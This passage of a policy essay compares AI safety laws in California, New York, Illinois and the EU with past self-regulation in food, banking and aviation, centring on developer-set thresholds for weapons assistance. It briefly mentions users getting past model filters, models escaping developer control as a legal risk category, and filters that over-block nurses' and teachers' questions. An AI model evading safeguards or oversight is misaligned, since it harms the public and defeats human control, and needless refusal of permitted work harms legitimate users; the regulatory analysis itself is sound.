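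Even a standard that plants meet can fail to achieve its purpose. The share of chicken parts carrying salmonella fell by 75 per cent between 2012 and 2020, according to the federal advisory committee on microbiological criteria for foods, NACMCF (2023). Salmonella illnesses did not fall correspondingly. A test for the presence of salmonella doesn't measure how much there is or how dangerous the strain is, so a plant can improve its score without making its chicken much safer.

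Fruit juice is the clearest success. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, compared the change in juice-related illness with the change in a comparison group, using outbreak data from 1998 to 2008, and found that the juice rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. Coglianese and Crum cite this result as evidence that management-based regulation works, but add that good results are "never guaranteed". The rule also required processors to reduce the most resistant germs 100,000-fold, which in practice meant pasteurisation or something equivalent, as Just Food reported. A hostile account, Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, gives all the credit to pasteurisation. That may be too harsh, but the government's numerical standard probably accounts for much of the success.

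Critics of HACCP also feared that it would ruin small firms. Muth, Karns and colleagues (2002), in *Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations*, counted plants that slaughtered red meat under federal inspection before the rule and while it was coming in:

| Plant size | Left, 1993–96 | Left, 1996–2000 | Entered, 1993–96 | Entered, 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
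| Very small (under 10 employees or $2.5 million in sales) | 12.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% | 13.0% |
| Small (10 to 500 employees) | 16.4% | 17.0% | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| Large (over 500 employees) | 3.4% | 1.6% | 11.9% | 0.0% |

More very small plants left, but more opened too, probably because the economy was strong. The second period also runs into early 2000, so it may be a little longer than the first. In a follow-up, *Did the Pathogen Reduction … Regulation Cause Slaughter Plants to Exit?*, Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns (2007) found that small plants were more likely to close while the rule was coming in but less likely afterwards. Cost was part of the problem. In *The Impact of HACCP on Costs and Product Exit*, Hooker, Nayga and Siebert (2002) found that very small plants paid more to comply even after allowing for their scale.

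California spares small AI developers from writing frameworks, so this burden matters little for AI. How the plants used their freedom matters more. In 27 interviews with industry experts, officials and plant managers, Muth and colleagues found that large plants had installed steam pasteurisers and hired as many as 20 extra quality-control staff. The smallest had typically added an hour a day to one person's duties, often the owner's, and tended to think the rule required fewer changes. Some of that difference reflects size, but firms also decided for themselves how much the same rule required.

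### Banks' own risk models

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Under an international accord of 1988, a bank generally needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to a company, however sound the company was. Basel II, which bank supervisors agreed on in 2004, let large banks use their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. The supervisors wrote the formula that converted each estimate into the capital the bank needed. A lower estimate meant less capital and a higher return for shareholders.

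On paper this was close to enforced self-regulation. A national supervisor had to approve a bank's model before the bank could use it to set capital, and the model had to meet minimum standards.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German banks, which moved their loans to the new system in stages from 2007. They report that banks estimated a lower risk of default on loans under their own models than on loans still awaiting the switch, yet borrowers defaulted more often on the loans under the models. The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that their lending staff knew about the risk that the models understated.

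Supervisors had approved the models but could not check every estimate the models produced. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2014) studied 115 banks in 21 countries and found that reported risk fell once a bank had approval. It fell most at banks that were short of capital, and in countries where supervisors had many such banks to oversee. Some of the fall may have been legitimate, since the reform was meant to improve measurement, but that would not explain why the fall was largest at banks short of capital.

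Basel II had barely taken effect when the financial crisis began, so it can't have been the main cause. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission had let five investment banks use a similar method from 2004. One of them, Bear Stearns, was meeting its capital requirement when it collapsed in March 2008. The commission's inspector general reported that year, in *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities*, that the commission had admitted four of the five banks before it had finished inspecting them.

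The calculation was also almost impossible to check, because the Basel formula was meant to give a bank enough capital for all but the worst year in a thousand, and no bank has a thousand years of records. In 2017 the supervisors decided to keep firm-written models but limit how far the models could reduce required capital. Once that limit is fully in force, a bank's total requirement can't fall below 72.5 per cent of what the supervisors' standard method would give.

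### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety standards for American aircraft but has long let manufacturers' employees certify much of the work on its behalf. At Boeing, the unit that did this had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had fewer than 50. The unit resembled Braithwaite's compliance group because Boeing paid its members but they were supposed to represent the regulator.

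Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, but during flight testing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, on the signal of a single sensor. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they did not.

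Aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour, and no single fault may cause one. These requirements cover only failures that an engineer classes as catastrophic. Boeing put unintended activation of MCAS in a less serious class because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, so the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply.

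Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In a simulator, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic", according to the House transportation committee's 2020 report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew this and did not pass it on. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

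The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. A MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor set off MCAS. That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. Another MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people.

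Public officials gave approval at every stage, but this safeguard failed because they depended on Boeing to tell them what had changed and how serious a failure would be. Their formal veto was of little use when they didn't know there was a reason to use it.

### The conditions for success, applied to weapons assistance

Firm-written rules seem to work best when inspectors visit often, officials can measure the harm, the regulator understands a plan well enough to reject it, and small failures happen often enough to learn from. This inference comes from a few industries, and nobody has tested the four conditions together. But it fits the advice in the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) that regulators should choose a design that suits the problem, the industry and their own capacity to enforce it.

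Inspection is the easiest of these to provide for AI. There are so few frontier developers that a small staff could visit all of them often. Inspectors, or outside auditors of the kind Illinois will require, could check whether a company ran the weapons tests it promised and whether it reported the results honestly.

A regulator able to judge the plan is harder to build, but governments have an advantage here that they lacked in banking and aviation. Some have run their own weapons programmes and hold secret knowledge about which steps most people fail at. A developer may know its model far better than the government does and still misjudge which answers would matter to an attacker. Companies would need to report changes to the agency as well as submit their first drafts, since they can retrain a model or loosen a filter after approval, much as Boeing altered MCAS.

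Measuring whether company rules prevent attacks is close to impossible. Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty attack with a model's help is one in 50 each year, and better rules would halve it. The chance of ten years without an attack is then about 82 per cent under the old rules and 90 per cent under the better ones, so a regulator could learn almost nothing about the quality of the rules from a decade without an attack. The National Academies note the same difficulty for high-hazard industries in general. If an attack did happen, investigators would have to find out whether the attacker had used a model, and then whether its answers had helped in a way that a library would not have.

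Regulators can measure substitutes, such as how much a model helps novices in a test or how often attackers get past its filters. These measures are useful, but salmonella on chicken parts was also a substitute, and it fell by three-quarters without a matching fall in illness. An AI company that chooses its own tests can also pick ones it expects to do well on.

The refusal line does have small failures. People often get past filters, usually without hurting anyone, and developers can learn from each case which gap to close. They can also learn from the complaints of nurses and chemistry teachers where a filter blocks too much. Developers can therefore improve their filters much as a meat plant improves its hygiene, by finding faults and fixing them.

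Companies get no such feedback on the capability threshold. A company that sets it too high may see nothing wrong for years, and the event that reveals the mistake could be the mass killing the threshold was supposed to prevent. The threshold is more like a bank's estimate of its worst year in a thousand, which supervisors had to accept or reject by its reasoning alone.

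## What California, New York and Illinois fix by law and what they leave to developers

Bank supervisors could reject a bank's model, but no official in California, New York or Illinois can reject a frontier developer's threshold for weapons assistance. Legislators in these states defined the catastrophe that worried them, required large developers to write a framework for recognising models that could cause it, and made it unlawful for developers to ignore that framework. New York and Illinois copied most of California's wording, so a close reading of California's act explains much of the other two. California's framework requirement is the only one already in force, since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

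### The definition of catastrophic risk

Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), as enacted, a model can pose a catastrophic risk by providing "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. In every case, there must be a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

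The legislature excluded lawful federal government activity, falls in a company's share price, and information that is publicly available outside AI models.

A developer can't undo these public decisions about weapons assistance by writing a different definition into its framework. But the legislature did not define "expert-level", "foreseeable" or "material", and a hard case would depend on those words. A model might match a specialist at one stage of a task and fail badly at the next, and the act gives no guidance on whether that is expert-level assistance.

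The act's definition of catastrophic risk only determines what developers must write about, which incidents they must report and which statements they must not make. The act doesn't forbid developers to release a model that poses such a risk. Braithwaite's minimum standards were limits that every company's rules had to meet, whereas California requires a framework to address catastrophic risk but not to bring it below any particular level.

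### What the developer writes

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. One is "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Others include the safeguards it applies in response to its tests, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and its internal governance. It must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards, which could one day include a public threshold for weapons, though none has been agreed yet.

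The verb "approaches" requires little of developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the nearly final bill, *SB 53* (2025), noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. One developer could set its threshold at a model that noticeably helps a novice, another could set it at a model that could replace a team of specialists, and both would have described how they define a threshold.

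The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, which no one has to approve. Since the 30 days run from the change, a developer could apparently loosen a threshold, release a model that would have crossed the old one, and publish its justification a few weeks later.

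A large developer must publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer's framework must also include the criteria that trigger updates. The developer must follow any criteria it has written for changing its thresholds, but if those criteria are loose, it can change the thresholds freely as long as it does so publicly.

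Redactions make the published documents harder to judge. A developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify its redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but the act gives no official a standing right to read the unredacted framework. The Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but ordinarily nobody outside the company would learn whether a redaction hid a dangerous detail or a weak test.

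### What officials receive and what they can do with it

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Any frontier developer must also tell the office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

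California generally requires developers to report weapons assistance only after a catastrophic risk has materialised and caused harm. If a user gets past the filters and obtains expert-level help with a weapon, but nobody is hurt, the developer generally doesn't have to report it. Such near misses would be some of the best evidence about whether a threshold was in the right place.

The act protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to stop them from reporting. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the company punishing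 them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

In Braithwaite's scheme, a compliance director who stayed silent after managers overruled the compliance group would commit a crime. California protects employees who report a danger but doesn't require them to report it. The protection applies even when the company has followed its framework exactly. The Attorney General can forward such a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but can't penalise the company under the act for the danger itself.

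The act lists the violations for which the Attorney General may seek a penalty from a large developer:

- failing to publish or send a required document
- making a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits
- failing to report an incident
- failing to comply with its own framework

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General may sue for it. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Frontier developers below the threshold must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

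### Whether anyone can reject a lax threshold

The Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no power over frameworks. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only on which models and companies the act should cover. Cities and counties can't intervene, because the act overrides any local rules adopted since 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Only the Attorney General could challenge a lax threshold, and would have to persuade a court that it broke one of the act's duties.

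The Attorney General might argue that the framework did not comply with the act. The act defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and courts must interpret its provisions liberally. A framework with no threshold, or with one that no conceivable model could reach, might fail on that basis, but a framework that was merely lenient would probably pass.

The ban on misleading statements looks more promising, because the act, not the company, defines "catastrophic risk". Suppose a company's tests suggest that its model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon, but the company has set its threshold so high that the model doesn't reach it. If the company announces that the model poses no catastrophic risk, the Attorney General can challenge the announcement under the statutory definition. But a careful company would announce only that the model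 had not reached the company's threshold, which would be true. The act also excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the evidence on uplift is so unsettled that many optimistic statements would qualify.

Company B, which measured its model against a rival's chatbot and installed no filter, would therefore be fairly safe from penalties in California. If it published that baseline, the Attorney General could penalise it for not making the promised comparison, but would struggle to penalise it for choosing a bad baseline.

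### What the drafting removed

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. SB 53 already had no such ban when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contrasted the two bills for a hearing in July 2025. Under that version of SB 53, a developer that released a model although doing so "would pose a catastrophic risk" had to publish its reasons.

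The duty to describe thresholds was itself a late addition. The committee inserted it that July, along with a duty to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold and what the developer had done about it. Other parts of the bill were stricter in the summer than in the version Newsom signed:

| Subject | Earlier text, summer 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All of a large developer's general-purpose models, unless it explained why it left some out | Only models above 10^26 operations |
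| Detail required | "Specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each subject |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Risk from internal use | Published assessments | Confidential summaries |
| Theft of a model | Report every case | Report only if it leads to death or bodily injury |
| Power to update which companies are covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
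| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

According to the committee's September analysis, the authors narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups had said they would oppose it unless it changed.

The casualty threshold, by contrast, became stricter, falling from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. But the enacted text also narrowed the definition by dropping harm from a single "scheme, or course of conduct", which the July text had counted. If a group used a model's help to carry out six linked attacks that killed 20 people each, the July definition would have covered the 120 deaths. Under the enacted definition, none of the attacks would qualify unless it caused enough property damage. Most of the duties attached to the definition also became weaker.

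CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces successive versions of the California bill, includes a summary of a deleted provision under which an auditor would have reported whether a developer had "substantially complied" with its own protocol. Removing it was a real loss, because it took away an outside check on whether companies keep their promises. But the audit would not have supplied public approval of those promises, since the auditor would not have judged whether they were good enough.

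The July text required developers to describe how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments of catastrophic risk. Deleting this requirement was a smaller change, but it may matter almost as much for thresholds. Anterola and colleagues complained that outsiders can't easily check whether a model has crossed a weapons threshold, and the requirement would at least have made developers disclose that difficulty.

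### New York's regulator

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the act's main provisions before they took effect. The new provisions are closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

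The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and lists the same ten subjects for a framework. Developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, which leaves less room for generalities than California's term "approaches". They must report critical incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and, as in California, only the Attorney General can seek them. The act has no audit requirement and no whistleblower provisions of its own.

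New York's main innovation is an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large frontier developers fund the office and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with it. The statement covers the company's identity, owners, addresses and contacts. Unlike a licensing authority, the office has no power under the act to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous.

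The office can also make rules to implement the act. It may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", and one example in the act is having developers send their frameworks to the office. It could probably go further and specify what counts as describing a threshold in detail. For example, a rule might require every developer to name the baseline for its uplift tests, which would at least make company B's choice of a rival's chatbot visible.

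The office would find it much harder to justify using this power to reject that choice. The legislature tied additional requirements to information that serves "safety and transparency" and wrote in its findings that it intended to increase transparency. It did not clearly give the office the power to send a framework back as too weak. Still, unlike California, New York has a regulator that could build expertise in reading frameworks and recommend changes to the law in its yearly reports.

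### What Illinois's auditors will check

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also uses California's definition and list of subjects. It has New York's scale of penalties and 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and most of California's protection for employees. Developers must file disclosure statements from 1 January 2027 but don't need a framework until 1 January 2028. A company that is already a large frontier developer on that date must also hire an independent auditor every year from then on.

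Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. It may see unredacted documents, although the developer can require it to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

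Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification. The act requires an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", and the audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and recommend better ways of ensuring compliance. The report need not assess whether a threshold is strict enough. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*, a notice from the sponsor's party, also describes the audits as "assessing compliance with the law".

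An auditor could still end up judging adequacy, because the report must contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. In Braithwaite's model, government inspectors checked whether a company's compliance group was independent and tough. Illinois gives a similar job to a private auditor whom the developer hires.

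How easily an auditor can check compliance with a framework also depends on its wording. To confirm that a developer kept a promise to release a model only with safeguards "sufficient" to prevent weapons misuse, the auditor has to judge what is sufficient. If the developer promises only to run a named test and have a committee review the result, the auditor can simply check the records. Such audits therefore give companies a reason to promise procedures instead of results. In both cases the auditor's standard comes from the developer's own document, and even a highly critical opinion on the threshold would not oblige anyone to change it.

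Audits should still be useful. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the aviation regulator knew of a dangerous test result and did not disclose it. An outsider with access to unredacted records has a better chance of finding such a result, at least if the developer promised to run the test and report it. The state can then penalise the developer if it broke its own framework.

### Models below the computing line

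New York and Illinois also adopted California's threshold of 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published figures on 4 December showing that most Claude models released during the year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, fell below that threshold.

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and refines it with another 2 × 10^25. The total is 8 × 10^25, so the model falls outside the laws. If the company later uses another 3 × 10^25 to update the model, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the updated version is a frontier model, even though no single stage exceeded the 10^26 threshold.

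Kaplan's figures would be less useful if they left out reinforcement learning, but *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification on Twitter that they include it. This report is second-hand, and Anthropic may not have added up the computation for successive versions of a model as the statutes require, so a few more Claude models could be covered. However, Kaplan also wrote that many of the models had used considerably less than 10^26 operations, and those probably fall outside the statutes however the operations are counted.

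The laws still apply to Anthropic. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on backslashN's post, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded it. Anthropic has published a framework under SB 53 that covers CBRN threats "for our frontier models". Whether a duty also covers Anthropic's smaller Claude models depends on its wording.

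Most of California's duties apply only to frontier models. These include the duties concerning the framework and its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, transparency reports, quarterly summaries about internal use, incident reports and statements about catastrophic risk. If a capable model isn't a frontier model, the act therefore doesn't require Anthropic to test it for weapons assistance, publish a result or tell the state if it contributes to an attack. The act only encourages incident reports for such models.

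The main exception is California's whistleblower chapter. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers any general-purpose model, so an employee of a frontier developer who warns the Attorney General about a smaller model is protected. The Illinois act uses its narrower definition throughout, so an employee there who reports a danger from the same model may not be protected. A developer can also choose to cover smaller models in its framework. It might then have to keep that promise, but a court would have to decide whether the state can enforce it for models the act doesn't otherwise cover.

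Anthropic still has commercial and moral reasons to test a smaller model that advances the frontier. But for smaller models the weapons threshold is again a company policy, as it was in 2023, with no legal penalty for ignoring it.

Outsiders also can't easily tell which models the laws cover, because developers don't have to publish how much computing power they used. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of one family of Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks several of those models probably fell below 10^26. If a developer releases a powerful model without a transparency report, the public can't know whether the developer broke the law or was exempt.

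Soon after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that more efficient training could put risky models below the act's computing-power threshold. It added that the act would not cover the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although American government tests had found them far easier to misuse than comparable American ones. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) made a similar point about laws that classify models by computing power. Brookings reported a concern that companies would deliberately stay just under the threshold. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which suggests that companies may stay under it without trying.

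California's legislators anticipated some of this, writing in the act's findings that models behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definition are due by 1 January 2027. But some of the models Kaplan described are at the frontier. The July 2025 bill would have dealt with them better, because it would have required any company with one model above the threshold to cover its other general-purpose models or explain why it had left them out. The September amendments removed that requirement.

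### The state laws against the elements of enforced self-regulation

The table compares the laws with the parts of Braithwaite's model. Asterisks again mark public approval and outside participation, the elements that answer the charge of private lawmaking.

| Element | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Yes, since January 2026 | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, from January 2028 |
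| Minimum standards | Required subjects, but no limit on how lax a threshold may be | The same, with description "in detail" | The same as California |
| Public approval* | No | No, though the office could require developers to submit frameworks | No |
| Outside participation* | None in writing frameworks | None in writing frameworks | None in writing frameworks |
| Internal enforcement | Developer describes its governance; no independent compliance group required | The same | The same, and an auditor assesses internal controls |
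| Duty to report when management overrules compliance staff | No, but staff who manage critical risks may report and have protection | No, and no protection in the act itself | No, but similar protection to California's |
| Public oversight | Officials receive reports; no routine inspections | A dedicated office receives reports and can make rules; no routine inspections | Officials receive reports; private auditors check compliance every year from 2028 |
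| Punishable breach | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

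## What the European Union's code of practice fixes and what it leaves to developers

European officials see far more of a developer's weapons policy than officials in California, New York or Illinois do. A company that signs the EU's code of practice gives the European Commission its unredacted safety framework and a written justification for releasing its most advanced models. But the company sets its own threshold and can release a model without waiting for the Commission to agree. Whether the Commission can later reject a threshold as too lax depends on how the voluntary code interacts with binding law.

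### A binding duty and a voluntary code

The binding part is Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. These companies must test their models, including by attacking them, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". They must also report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article contains nothing about frameworks or thresholds.

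The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. It therefore covers a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which the state laws do not, and the same is probably true of many of the Claude models in Kaplan's figures. The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the European threshold, in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold and explore tests of capability. Raising the threshold tenfold without adding such tests would recreate the gap in the American laws.

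A company may rely on a code of practice to show that it meets its duties under Article 55. A company that doesn't must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a signatory could follow every measure in the code and still face a claim that it had failed to reduce a weapons risk. Article 55 attaches a presumption of conformity to harmonised European standards, not to codes. An early assessment, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), therefore overstated the code's legal effect when it described the reward for following the code as a "presumption of conformity".

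Article 56, in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, required two public bodies to assess whether the code covered the duties in Article 55. These were the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, and the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission and the Board confirmed that the code was adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Their approval covers the code's instructions for writing a weapons threshold, but not the thresholds that companies write by following them.

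### Writing a weapons tier

Signatories define "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of danger, and the start of each tier serves as a capability threshold. They can't leave out weapons, because Appendix 1.4 of the safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The CBRN entry covers "enabling" attacks or accidents, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Unlike California's definition, it sets no casualty threshold and doesn't require expert-level help. A model that made it much easier to kill 20 people with a chemical weapon would not meet California's definition but might meet Europe's, though lawyers could argue about whether harm on that scale is systemic. The word "significantly" is no more precise than the wording developers had already chosen for themselves.

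A signatory must test the model with methods that are at least state of the art, work out how the harm could occur, and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

Under Measure 4.1, the company then defines its tiers. They must be "appropriate", measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why using them this way ensures that the risk is acceptable.

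Suppose a company's first tier is noticeable help to a novice and its second is help equal to an experienced specialist's. When its model reaches the second tier, the company must write a third, so its framework always describes a tier more dangerous than its current model. The company must also estimate when its models will reach that tier, which gives officials some warning. But it doesn't have to treat any tier as unacceptable. It may decide that a filter makes the second tier acceptable, and a year later decide the same about the third because the filter has improved.

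The code requires tiers to be measurable, which rules out the vaguest promises. But a company can meet this requirement by naming a score on a particular test, in which case the tier is only as good as that test.

Companies must also leave a safety margin when they apply their tiers, to allow for improvements to the model after testing, tests that did not bring out its full ability, and users who get around its safeguards. If a tier began at 80 per cent on some test, and the testers thought better prompting could add ten points, a cautious company would treat a score of 72 as having reached the tier. The company chooses the size of the margin, which must be appropriate for the risk.

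Measure 4.2 has no counterpart in the American laws. Under it, a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take the necessary steps, which can include withholding or recalling the model, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This is a real prohibition, but whether it applies depends on the company's own finding. The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" but not "acceptable", so a company with lenient criteria will seldom have to stop.

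Company B, which found no danger because its model was no more helpful than a rival's chatbot, would find it harder to make that argument under the code. Signatories can skip parts of the process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but only if they know the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards well. Company B doesn't know its rival's product that well, so it would have to do the full assessment and then justify why matching a competitor made the risk acceptable. It could still try to make that case, since the code includes studies of other models on the market among the evidence a company may gather.

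### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

A signatory must "confirm" its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming it. The glossary defines confirmation as approval under the company's own governance procedures. The Office therefore has a new signatory's framework for at least a week before the first release, but the company doesn't have to wait for a reply.

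The company must also hand over a model report by the day of release. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, but the justification for release is still due by release day. This justification must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins, and identify the conditions under which the reasoning would no longer hold. The full report contains the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can ask for more, so they can check some of the company's conclusions themselves.

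Signatories must also report later changes, something Boeing did not fully do with MCAS. A signatory that deliberately loosened a weapons filter, and so undermined its earlier justification, would have to complete a new assessment and update its report before releasing the change. Near misses can also require an update, so the AI Office might learn of a user who extracted serious help with a weapon but hurt nobody, whereas California's officials generally would not.

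Under Measure 7.1, a signatory's report to the Office must also list the topics on which it intends the model to refuse instructions, and include the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything). An entry for "chemical weapons" would not show whether the model answers the nurse in the earlier example, though. In their recitals, Samwald and colleagues encourage methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, but the list doesn't have to show how many legitimate questions a model blocks.

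The public sees much less, because Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The signatory can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards, along with sensitive commercial information. California, by contrast, requires developers to publish the framework itself. Europeans may therefore learn more about some companies' weapons thresholds from California's required disclosures than from the code's.

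### Who wrote the code and who signed it

The Commission appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the three that wrote the safety chapter, with six vice-chairs. The chairs released the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in November 2024 and invited written comments from participants. AI companies, civil society and independent experts gave feedback in further rounds, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. More than 1,400 stakeholders gave input, according to Henry Papadatos, who wrote the AI Frontiers assessment and had submitted comments himself.

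An obvious complaint is that AI companies helped to shape their own rules. Each company still decides what counts as an acceptable risk, which is the freedom companies had most reason to want. Papadatos counted this discretion among the code's gaps. The industry also applied pressure openly, and he cited a letter in which 46 technology chief executives asked for a two-year pause in the duties on general-purpose AI.

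There are good replies to the charge that industry dictated the code. The people who drafted it did not represent AI companies, and the companies' critics could comment too. The text also went beyond existing practice. When it appeared, according to Papadatos, Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation, Meta's omitted loss of control, and companies typically measured what a model could do without estimating how likely harm was. The companies also did not get the pause they wanted. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

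Papadatos also gives an innocent explanation for developers' discretion over tiers: AI risk management is too immature for regulators to set thresholds for every risk. Anterola and colleagues tried and failed to derive a common figure for biological weapons, which supports his explanation in that area.

But the consultation was about the code, and a company doesn't have to consult anyone when it writes its own weapons tier. Its framework must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed, and the company can apparently comply by saying that they have no influence.

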